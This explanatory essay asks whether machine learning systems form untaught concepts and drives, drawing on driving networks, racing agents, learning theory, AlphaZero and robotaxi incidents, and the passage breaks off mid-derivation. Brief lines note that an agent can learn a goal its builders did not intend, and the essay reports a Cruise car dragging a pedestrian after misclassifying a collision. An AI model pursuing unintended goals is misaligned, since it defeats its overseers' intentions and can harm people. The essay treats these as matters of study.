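# Whether machine learning systems can acquire concepts and drives they were never explicitly taught

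## What counts as being taught, and what counts as a concept or a drive

In machine learning, a system's behaviour comes from examples or feedback rather than from rules a programmer writes. The builders choose a task, such as steering a car or predicting the next word of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until it performs that task well. Since before the first electronic computers, people have argued about whether a machine can acquire something its makers didn't put in, such as a concept nobody named for it or a goal nobody gave it. The answer bears on how well these systems can handle unforeseen situations and whether they might come to pursue things their makers never wanted.

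Whether a child or a machine learning system has learned something untaught depends largely on what "taught" covers. A child who has never had a lesson on cars learns what a car is, roughly how to wash one and why its owner would bother, largely from being around people who do these things. But adults also name cars for children and hand them sponges, which could count as teaching. A network that engineers train to keep a car in its lane is trained only to produce the right steering angle. Its recordings include plenty of other cars, though, and it does learn some things about roads that nobody pointed out to it.

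### How training works

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a small lane-keeping system built by the chip company NVIDIA. The team mounted cameras behind a windscreen and recorded the view along with a human driver's steering. Each picture, paired with the driver's steering command at that moment, is one training example. The system is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, of which it has about 250,000. It takes in a picture and outputs a steering command. A program compares that command with the driver's, works out which direction each weight should move to shrink the error, and moves it slightly that way. The process then repeats with more pictures.

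The quantity that these nudges lower is the objective. Here it is the average squared error,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the driver's command for picture $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's proposal and $N$ is the number of pictures. An objective that training lowers is also called a loss. No term in this one mentions lanes, road edges or cars.

The engineers still had a large influence on what the network learned, because they chose the examples. They had about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey, in sun, fog and snow. They removed every stretch in which the driver was changing lanes or turning off, and raised the share of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Competent drivers rarely drift off the road, so the recordings contained little about how to recover. The engineers therefore shifted and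 rotated images artificially and paired each with a command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. The resulting range of situations, with their frequencies, is the training distribution. A situation that differs in kind from anything in it is out-of-distribution.

Reinforcement learning can train a system on tasks where nobody can supply the right answer at every moment. The system, called the agent, acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high reward. Its learned rule for choosing actions is called its policy. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) describes a reward for a racing game that scores the agent's driving without specifying how to take a bend. The agent gains points for progress along the centre line of the track and loses them for leaving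 the track, touching a wall or steering erratically. The off-track penalty at each step is $-(s_t - s_{t-1})|v_t|$, where $s_t$ is the total time so far with at least three tyres off the track and $v_t$ is the velocity, so cutting a corner at higher speed brings a larger penalty.

### Five grades of teaching

A thing that a system might learn can stand in five relations to its training:

1. Programmed. A person writes the rule. The robot maker Figure, for instance, had 109,504 lines of hand-written code for moving its humanoid robots' bodies. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company has since replaced them with a network trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and on practice in simulation.
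2. Labelled. A person attaches the name or the right answer, such as "car" on a photograph.
3. Demonstrated or rewarded. Somebody performs the action for the system to imitate, or a score goes up when the system does it.
4. Present in the data but not singled out. Parked cars appear in the steering videos, and no label or reward refers to them.
5. Absent. The data contain no trace of it.

Explicit teaching means programming, labelling, demonstrating or rewarding the very thing to be learned. Material that merely appears in the data does not count. The description "explicitly taught" applies to each thing a system learns, not to the system as a whole. For example, NVIDIA's engineers demonstrated steering to their network, but they stress that they never trained it to detect the outline of a road.

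Five kinds of system differ greatly when the task is to learn what the child knows about cars. The last row of the table assumes that nobody has demonstrated a car wash to the robot.

| System | What a car looks like | How to wash one | Why anyone would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping network | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Image classifier with a "car" label | Labelled | Absent, apart from stray photographs | Absent |
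| Racing-game agent | Present, as opponents on the track | Absent | Absent |
| Language model | Present, as descriptions | Present | Present |
| Household robot | Present, in web pictures and text | Gripping and wiping demonstrated, the whole job absent | Present, in text |

Even when its training data is labelled, a network can learn things the labels don't teach. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found a unit that responds to cars. The unit combines signals for wheels in the lower part of its field of view with signals for windows in the upper part. The label on a photograph says what kind of thing it shows, but not how the parts fit together.

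The racing agent could learn much about how a car brakes and slides, but nothing about dirt. Its builders may also help it indirectly. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) built an agent that races using a camera view and the car's own sensors. During training, however, a second network that evaluates the agent's driving receives information from outside the car, such as the exact positions of opponents.

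A language model trains on text, and its objective is to predict the next word or piece of a word. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody needs to label anything; this is self-supervised learning. People write about mud, road salt, rust and what the neighbours think, which puts all three parts of the child's knowledge into the data without singling any of them out. (Companies that turn such a model into an assistant then add demonstrated answers and rewards, so the finished product is no longer a pure case.)

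Household robots are trained with nearly every grade of teaching. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a network already trained on pictures and text, then adds human demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of earlier robot systems acting on their own, and videos of people doing tasks. Human annotators score episodes from 1 to 5 for quality and mark the mistakes, so even failed attempts are labelled. Data about people can make a large difference. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, with chores such as folding towels and making beds, while a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. But a recording of someone folding a towel is hard to assign to one grade, because it demonstrates folding and also happens to show what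 bathrooms look like and where people keep towels. A robot that could wash a car the way a child could is still some way off, since most household tasks have no robot in commercial use, according to Epoch AI's 2026 review *Where autonomy works*.

### Two tests for a concept

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main options: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects. Abstract objects are little help with a question about learning, since they would exist whether or not anyone learned them. This report combines the other two options, so a concept here is an internal representation that picks out a kind of thing and that the system can use to predict, reason or act in new situations.

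*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates representation with a "feature", a pattern of internal activity, that researchers found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge. It becomes active when a text mentions the bridge in any of several languages or describes it without naming it, and when the model receives a picture of it. Sensitivity is not enough, because a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond. The researchers therefore checked for specificity too, and found that the strongest activity occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. One of the units that Olah and colleagues describe would fail this check, since it responds both to the fronts of cars and to the faces and legs of cats. The network as a whole might still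 pass, because a representation can be spread over many units.

A system can contain information without using it. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that processes in one brain area cannot use a state in another area if that state has no way of influencing them, however easily a scientist could decode it. For this reason, Beckmann and Queloz, following the philosophers Yetman and Williams, ask that a feature play a causal role in the relevant behaviour and help explain why the system succeeds. When researchers forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This clearly shows a causal role, but it is weaker evidence that the feature explains success, because the intervention produced a mistake. A more direct check would be to switch the feature off and see whether answers about the bridge get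 worse.

NVIDIA's lane-keeping network, later named PilotNet, allows something close to both tests on actual cars. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) traced which parts of a picture produced the most activity through the network's layers. These were lane markings, road edges, bushes, parked cars and, in one case, a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared in training. When they moved only those regions sideways, the steering changed nearly as much as when they moved the whole picture. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect. So whatever inside PilotNet responds to parked cars does control the steering. It is less clear whether that response is specific to parked cars, because a row of bushes also marks where the road ends, and a network that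 treated both simply as "edge" would give the same result.

### Drives, with or without feelings

A drive is a lasting tendency to bring about some outcome across varied situations, wherever it came from. This definition is based on behaviour, so it can be applied without deciding whether machines are conscious or have feelings. Alan Turing (1950) defined reward and punishment in the same way. He described a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely to, and he remarked that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings.

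Suppose a household robot washes a car because its owner asked it to. The robot is complying with a request, which is not yet evidence that it has a drive to keep cars clean. The evidence would be much stronger if the robot went out unprompted after a muddy week, fetched a bucket when it could not find the hose, and returned to the job after an interruption. A language model may explain at length why people wash cars without having any tendency to get one washed.

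Reward and drive are also easy to confuse. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the weights, and it can disappear once training ends. A drive, if there is one, is a tendency of the trained policy to bring about certain outcomes. The Gran Turismo reward measured progress along the centre line, but a policy that drove fast wherever the tarmac led might score just as well on ordinary tracks. Telling it apart from a policy that pursued progress along the centre line would require an unusual track.

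### The sceptical claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the sceptical claim is that a system can never acquire a concept or drive that nobody taught it. The weak form is only that a system trained narrowly, on one task and the data for that task, will not acquire concepts or drives that fall outside them.

The strong form goes back to Ada Lovelace's notes from the 1840s on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions "to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing gave several replies. One is that machines often surprise him, but a sceptic can grant this, since a programmer may fail to foresee what his own orders amount to. A better reply is that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any digital machine that did learn for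 itself, if such a machine is possible. Lovelace's remark therefore fits the evidence she had but doesn't set a limit on what machines can do.

Turing also proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He says an adult mind comes from its initial state, its education, and "other experience, not to be described as education". His plan covers only the child program and the teaching, yet a child learns most of what it knows about cars from that other experience, without a lesson. Turing did recognize that if rewards and punishments are the teacher's only channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. A child who had to learn a poem that way, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is hard to reconcile with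 the idea that we must know how to order whatever the machine does. NVIDIA's engineers similarly had to invent a method to find out what their own network was responding to.

The software architect Brendan Dixon made a modern version of the strong claim in *If You Think Common Sense Is Easy to Acquire…* (Mind Matters, 2019), writing that self-driving cars "can and will do only what their training data taught them". The strength of this claim depends largely on what "taught" means. If it means explicit teaching, a single concept that a system formed from unlabelled material and that passed both tests would refute the claim. If it covers everything the data contain, the claim is much harder to refute, but the machine is then in much the same position as a child, who would also have no concept of a car without ever having seen or heard of one. The remaining question would be whether a system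 can get from what its data contain to something they do not. Dixon also argues that children have minds to train and AI has only circuits, but no result about what a system learns could count against that.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Dixon quotes, is closer to the weak claim. She called the systems of the time "narrow and unreliable", doubted that more training data alone would be enough, and hoped that training machines more as we train children might help. The weak claim is much harder to refute. Even if a car wash appeared in the lane-keeping network's recordings, telling it apart from a petrol station would not reduce the steering error, so nothing in the training would lead the network to learn the difference.

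## What a narrowly trained system learns and what it leaves out

The lane-keeping network, trained on recordings of thousands of New Jersey roads, could learn to follow the white line or to keep a fixed distance from the grass. Both rules produce the same steering on most of those roads, so the recordings don't determine which one it learns.

### Why examples never fix the rule

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use bowls of oats to show how many rules a set of examples can leave possible. The task is to predict whether a bowl will be tasty from three yes-or-no facts: whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it smells bad. That makes $2^3 = 8$ possible bowls. A rule labels each bowl as tasty or not, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

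Suppose a learner has tasted six of the bowls and disliked them all. Of the 256 rules, 252 contradict at least one of those tastings. The other four differ only on the last two bowls, 110 and 111. The table compares a cautious learner, which predicts that neither is tasty, with a hopeful one, which predicts that 111 is.

| The truth about the last two bowls | Cautious learner gets right | Hopeful learner gets right |
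|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 1 |
| Only 111 is tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Only 110 is tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |

Every other learner also averages 50%, even one that always predicts the opposite of what it has seen. Each unseen bowl is tasty under two of the four remaining rules and not tasty under the other two, so either guess is wrong under two of them. More features or more examples would not change this, as long as some cases remain unseen.

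Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved general versions of this result, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing the learning method that does best on examples held back from training. The theorems imply that, averaged over all possible truths, choosing the method that does worst works just as well.

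That sounds absurd because the averaging gives all four completions equal weight, which assumes that six bad bowls tell us nothing about the seventh. Nobody could learn anything in such a world. Wolpert answered that anyone who favours a particular method must show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs to justify the equal weights and hasn't done so. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula in which a method's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of truths it is actually applied to.

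The weaker claim is enough here. If the examples don't pick out one rule, something else has to.

### What the learner brings with it

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this other ingredient "bias", meaning any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the examples. The usual term is now inductive bias. The cautious learner's inductive bias is to expect more of the same.

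Some biases make certain rules impossible to learn. A learner that can only draw straight lines, for example, will never find a curved boundary, whatever the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also describes soft biases, where the network can represent a huge range of rules but favours some over others. PilotNet has a restrictive bias because it applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture, so whatever a detector learns about a road edge on the left also applies on the right.

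NVIDIA's engineers put that bias into the design, but it contains nothing about roads, so it isn't explicit teaching in the sense used here. It is closer to what Turing called the initial state of the mind. It also helps make untaught concepts possible, because a learner with no bias could store its examples but would have no basis for choosing an answer about a new case.

The inductive biases of neural networks seem to suit real-world data fairly well. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a list of yes-or-no labels is generated by coin tosses, the chance that any program could shorten it by 20 bits or more is under two in a million. But the researchers were able to compress the labels on real data a great deal, using trained networks as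 the compression programs.

They also found that networks favour simple patterns even in kinds of data their designers never had in mind. When they turned tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures, networks built for photographs still favoured the correct labels over random ones. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that a short formula can generate. Untrained GPT models with random weights did the same, which is the most telling result because their preference can't have come from the data.

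It is less clear why this preference leads to good predictions. According to classical learning theory, if a learner can choose only from a limited range of rules, then with enough examples its error on those examples is probably close to its error on new ones. Modern networks can choose from so many rules that this guarantee is too weak to be useful, yet they often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases. Many researchers explain this by saying that training finds the simplest of the rules that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of the whole range of rules, while the newer accounts concern the simplicity of a single rule, such as small weights or a short description. No theorem connects those properties to accuracy on new data. If they are right, nobody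 can yet work out from a network's design which concepts it will form, so people have to train it and examine the result, as NVIDIA's engineers did.

### Shortcuts

A simple rule can also be the wrong one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the usual preference for simplicity hurts, and lists shortcut learning as a known case. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. One of its examples is a network that seemed to recognise cows but failed on images of cows away from grass.

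Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will take a shortcut. They use the task of sorting photographs into water birds and land birds, in which water in the background usually gives the answer away. They treat the network as if it were looking for the shortest message that would let somebody else reconstruct all the labels. The message has to describe the rule and then correct the rule's mistakes. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, its expected length is

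$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe rule $p$, $N$ is the number of training pictures and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per picture that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A rule about the background is short but makes more mistakes. A rule about beaks and feet is longer and more accurate. Setting the two totals equal gives the number of pictures at which the better rule starts to pay:

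$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{bird}} - L_{\text{background}}}{D_{\text{background}} - D_{\text{bird}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule about birds needs 10,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per picture. The background rule then gives the shorter total description until there are 100,000 pictures. Photographs of ducks on lawns would make the switch to the bird rule happen sooner, because correcting the background rule's mistakes would take more bits. But if every duck in the collection is on water, the bird rule saves nothing, and no number of similar photographs will bring about the switch.

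Likewise, a million more hours of motorway driving wouldn't teach the lane-keeping network to tell a car wash from a petrol station. This makes the weak sceptical claim more precise. Even if the data contain a distinction, a system will learn it only if doing so reduces error on the training task by enough to justify the resources needed to learn it.

On this account, more data can also do harm. With enough pictures, it becomes worthwhile for a network to learn a very elaborate rule that identifies where each photograph comes from and uses what is typical of that place. Such a rule does better on the training data than one about birds alone but may fail somewhere new. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while a set of watermarks was reliable but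 took a lot of memorising. As the data grew, the networks moved between solutions in the way the theory predicts. However, the task is artificial, and nobody has measured these description lengths for something like a driving system.

### How far a rule carries into a new domain

A system that relies on a shortcut usually looks fine until it is moved. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied how a rule learned in one domain, the source $S$, performs in another, the target $T$. In its basic form, their bound is

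$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of cases that rule $h$ gets wrong in the source and target domains. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules the learner could have chosen, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single available rule achieves.

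If a network misjudges 2% of cases at home, the distance term is 0.15 and $\lambda$ is 0.03, it could be wrong on up to 20% of cases in the new place. The distance term comes from pairs of rules like "follow the white line" and "keep your distance from the grass", which rarely disagree in New Jersey but might disagree constantly on a road with fresh markings and no verge. The home data gave no way to choose between them.

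The $\lambda$ term accounts for cases where the same picture requires different answers in different places. A picture of an unmarked lane might look the same in New Jersey and in Devon, but the correct answer is to keep right in New Jersey and left in Devon. No rule based only on the picture can be correct in both, so $\lambda$ is large even when the two sets of pictures look identical. Engineers can estimate the distance between the two sets using unlabelled pictures from the new place, but they need some correct answers from there to estimate $\lambda$.

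The bound is only an upper limit, so a network may do far better than it guarantees. The bound provides no information when its right-hand side exceeds 1.

### When competence requires a world model

Reaching many different goals, each over many steps, requires a lot more of a system than steering picture by picture. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough set of such goals must have learned a world model, an internal model from which the consequences of actions can be predicted. The theorem supports the optimists' view that systems can learn concepts they were never explicitly taught, and it holds however the agent was built or trained.

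The setting is a world with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each of its goals is a sequence, such as "reach the door, then open it", or several sequences joined by "or". The depth $n$ of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The failure rate $\delta$ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent reaches a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 10% reaches it with probability at least 0.72.

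In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. For example, it might have to push a sticky door ten times, with a 70% chance that the door opens on each push. Before it starts, it must press one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it presses the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. The right button is better when $k$ is 6, with a 65% chance of success, and the left button is better when $k$ is 7, with a 62% chance. A competent agent therefore switches buttons between 6 and 7, so an observer who tries every $k$ can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten without looking inside the agent. The observer can repeat this procedure for every action in every state.

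If $P$ is the true probability of an outcome and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate that can be read off the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with $P = 0.5$ and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error bound at a goal depth of 11 is $\sqrt{0.5/(10 \times 0.9)} \approx 0.24$. The estimate could then lie anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74, which is too imprecise to be a good model. At a depth of 101, the bound falls to $\sqrt{0.5/(100 \times 0.9)} \approx 0.07$, so the agent's choices must reflect a probability close to the true one.

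Nobody rewards this agent for modelling anything. The rewards go to reaching goals, and the model is something the agent can't do without. The proof also needs only a small set of goals, $n$ simple either-or choices for the outcome in question. Richens and colleagues infer that there are sets of simple tasks whose mastery implies enough knowledge to handle, in principle, any other task in the same world. This is about the best theoretical case there is against the strong sceptical claim. (Networks that only predict text may form world models too, by another route.)

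The theorem shows that the information in such a model is present in the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show how the agent uses that information, for planning or anything else. A policy could encode how often the door opens without any internal pattern that stands for doors, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the agent has concepts.

The theorem also allows an agent to miss rare events. With the same failure rate and a goal depth of 101, the error bound for an outcome that happens 1% of the time is about 0.015. This is larger than the probability itself, so an agent that treated the outcome as impossible would still satisfy the theorem.

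The team tested the method in a tiny, randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions, with agents that had learned from random wandering. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and they improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues also proved that a policy can be perfect for every goal that must come true immediately after the first action, even though nothing about the probabilities of each action's outcomes can be worked out from it. Suppose one handle opens a door more often than another. A short-sighted agent would pick the better handle whether the odds were 90% against 80% or 20% against 10%. PilotNet is closer to this short-sighted agent than to one with longer-term goals. Its training scored each steering command separately, so it could steer well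 without containing any model of what happens next.

### Imperfect sight and partial competence

Real agents rarely see everything, and many act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided their failure rate is below one half. The new bound is looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for the outcome with $P = 0.5$, a 10% failure rate and a goal depth of 101.

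Cifuentes himself points out that the extension, oddly, applies even to a world in which every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. It only has to make the right first choice between the two buttons, after which moving at random is as good as any other strategy. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Most goals that people give to machines are probably somewhere in between.

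The assumption of wide competence is harder to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent that decides from the current state alone will do worse than that rate on some sufficiently long goal. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore studied agents that are good at only some goals. They found that if an agent does well on goals that depend on one particular outcome, its policy must encode an accurate probability for that outcome. This result doesn't show that the policy encodes anything accurate about the rest of the world.

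They illustrated this in a maze with 625 positions, where an agent planned its routes using a patchy model learned from random exploration. The team first worked out which parts of the model were accurate, then put a key and a door in those parts and a pen and paper elsewhere. The agent took a nearly ideal route when sent to unlock the door, but wandered and often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper. Because the team chose the positions knowing where the model was accurate, the result tests their method but doesn't show how often such gaps occur. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion for robots handling blocks on a table. A robot that reliably does what it intends must have a model of the actions involved, but those actions can be a small part of everything that could happen on the table.

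A system could drive superbly and have no concept of washing, because whether it reaches its destination depends on what the brakes, the road surface and other drivers do, not on what soapy water does to dried mud. If soapy water made mud stick harder, the best possible driving agent would drive exactly as before.

The conclusion changes if dirt affects the driving. Suppose mud builds up on the camera during long trips, and the agent can squirt water at the lens. The reward still depends only on the journey, and nobody demonstrates cleaning. But an agent trained over whole trips would do better if it learned what water does to mud, and it might well come to squirt the lens before it became too dirty to see through. That would be a small part of the child's knowledge of how to wash a car. The agent wouldn't learn to clean the doors, because dirt there doesn't affect the journey.

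### A paddle and a chessboard

Researchers have tested narrow training most thoroughly in games, because they can change the rules at will. In the old arcade game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on the game, then tested it on altered versions without further training. The agent's score collapsed when they raised the paddle by a few pixels, a change that a person who had mastered Breakout would barely notice. The agent also did badly when they put a wall in the middle of the screen.

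This agent showed hardly any *transfer*, the use of what was learned on one task to do better on another. The paddle was always at the same height during training, so a rule linking pixel patterns to joystick moves earned as many points as a rule about a paddle meeting a ball. A concept of the paddle as an object that could be elsewhere would not have helped during training. Similarly, when the training reward fits more than one goal, an agent can learn a different goal from the one its builders intended.

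Kansky and colleagues also built a system that learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, and it handled the raised paddle. However, it received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture, so its builders had already given it much of what the standard agent lacked. The standard agent still did not match it when given object information, which suggests that detecting the paddle was only part of the difficulty.

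The best evidence that a narrowly trained system can learn concepts it was never taught is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. DeepMind programmed in the rules of chess and rewarded the system for winning. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues looked for ideas that human players use, such as king safety or which side has the stronger pieces. They tested how well a simple formula could compute each idea from the network's internal activity. For many of the ideas, the formulas did poorly early in training and much better later.

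A formula of this sort shows that the information is present, but that is only the first of the two tests for a concept. The researchers also compared AlphaZero's estimates of who was winning with the pieces on the board. As training went on, the piece values implied by those estimates came to roughly match the ones in chess books, with a queen worth far more than a knight. The network therefore probably uses at least this idea, even though nobody had told it what the pieces are worth.

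In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players don't have. They searched its internal activity for patterns that help explain its choice of moves, then discarded those that also appear in human games and those they couldn't teach to another network by example. They turned the remaining patterns into puzzles for four leading grandmasters, who tried some, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried new puzzles built on the same ideas. All four did better the second time. With so few players, some of the gain may be due to practice, although grandmasters have already had a lot of practice at chess puzzles.

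So a narrowly trained system can form concepts that nobody taught it, including some that no human had. This is hard to square with the strong sceptical claim, although a sceptic could point out that AlphaZero's makers programmed the consequences of every move, which most systems have to learn. The weak claim is still consistent with these findings. Winning at chess repeatedly depends on king safety, so learning the concept helps AlphaZero, whereas the height of the Breakout paddle never made any difference during training. McGrath, Schut and their colleagues found only chess concepts in AlphaZero, and they didn't test it outside the game it was trained on, as the raised paddle did with the Breakout agent.

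### Edge cases on the road

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that this limit would hold back driverless cars. He made the case again in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* in August 2023, days after California let Cruise and Waymo run their cars around the clock throughout San Francisco. Marcus argued that the real world produces endless edge cases, situations so unusual that the training data contain little or nothing like them, and that nobody had worked out how to build a car that could deal with them. A driverless car had just got stuck in wet concrete, and ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre.

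Marcus had made the same point in a 2016 interview, using a parade as his example. A person with little experience of parades can still see the crowd and decide to stop and wait. A car that relies on similarity to its training data may have no example that is similar enough. Marcus's argument goes further than the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which implies that a car may perform poorly in unfamiliar situations but not how often it will encounter them. He claims that cars will keep encountering them on ordinary streets, and that only reasoning can handle them.

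Within two months, a Cruise car faced a case of this kind. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as an impact on its side and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

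Waymo's record is much better than one would expect from Marcus's argument. By early 2026 it was carrying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its benchmark for human drivers over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. If Marcus meant that edge cases would make driverless cars more dangerous than human drivers, he was wrong about Waymo.

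The remaining failures do look like the ones he described. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but many first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. The staff could not keep up, and stopped cars blocked junctions. A system can have a low crash rate and still fail in odd ways, because a situation that comes up once in a million miles hardly affects the average.

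School buses are an even clearer example. In Texas, drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's cars in Austin repeatedly drove past buses with their signs out, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software to correct this, a form of explicit teaching that covers one situation at a time. The local school district reported more violations even after an update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. A human driver who had never learned the rule might still stop after seeing small children and guessing what they would do next.

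Waymo has also started to use knowledge from outside driving. In December 2025 it described a system that uses a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to interpret rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. This version was further trained on driving. Few driving recordings show a burning car, but Gemini's original training data included plenty of text and pictures about fire.

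## How concepts form from prediction, without labels

Gemini, the general-purpose model behind Waymo's system for interpreting rare scenes, learned about fire mostly through self-supervised training, by predicting missing pieces of data. A concept forms in this kind of training only if it improves the predictions.

### From a missing word to a feature

Suppose the last word of each of these sentences is hidden, and a language model has to predict it:

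- The car wouldn't start, so he checked the *battery*.
- The hatchback wouldn't start, so he checked the *battery*.
- She parked the car and locked the *doors*.
- After the muddy lane, the taxi needed a *wash*.

The model turns the visible words into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and uses that to compute a score $s_w$ for every word $w$ it might predict. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss depends on the probability of the word that was actually there:

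$$p_w = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}, \qquad L = -\ln p_{\text{right}}$$

If the model gives "battery" a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0. At 50% it is about 0.7.

Training then needs the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each number in the model changed slightly. For the scores, this is simply

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_w} = p_w - y_w$$

where $y_w$ is 1 for the right word and 0 for every other word. With "battery" at 5%, its gradient is −0.95, so training pushes its score up. If "oven" had 10%, its gradient would be +0.10, and training would push its score down. The same calculation runs backwards through the network and adjusts every weight that contributed to the scores, including the ones that respond to "hatchback".

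Suppose, with invented numbers, that English has 20 words for cars that help predict 50 other words, such as "battery", "doors" and "wash". A network could store a separate link for each pair, which needs 1,000 links. It could also link all 20 words to one shared feature, and link that feature to the 50 others, which needs only 70. The shared version is the shorter rule, on the account Marty and colleagues gave of water birds.

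The shared feature also learns from more examples. If $f_i$ is how active the feature is in sentence $i$, and $v_w$ is the strength of its link to word $w$, then the gradient for that link is a sum over all the sentences:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial v_w} = \sum_i f_i \left(p_w^{(i)} - y_w^{(i)}\right)$$

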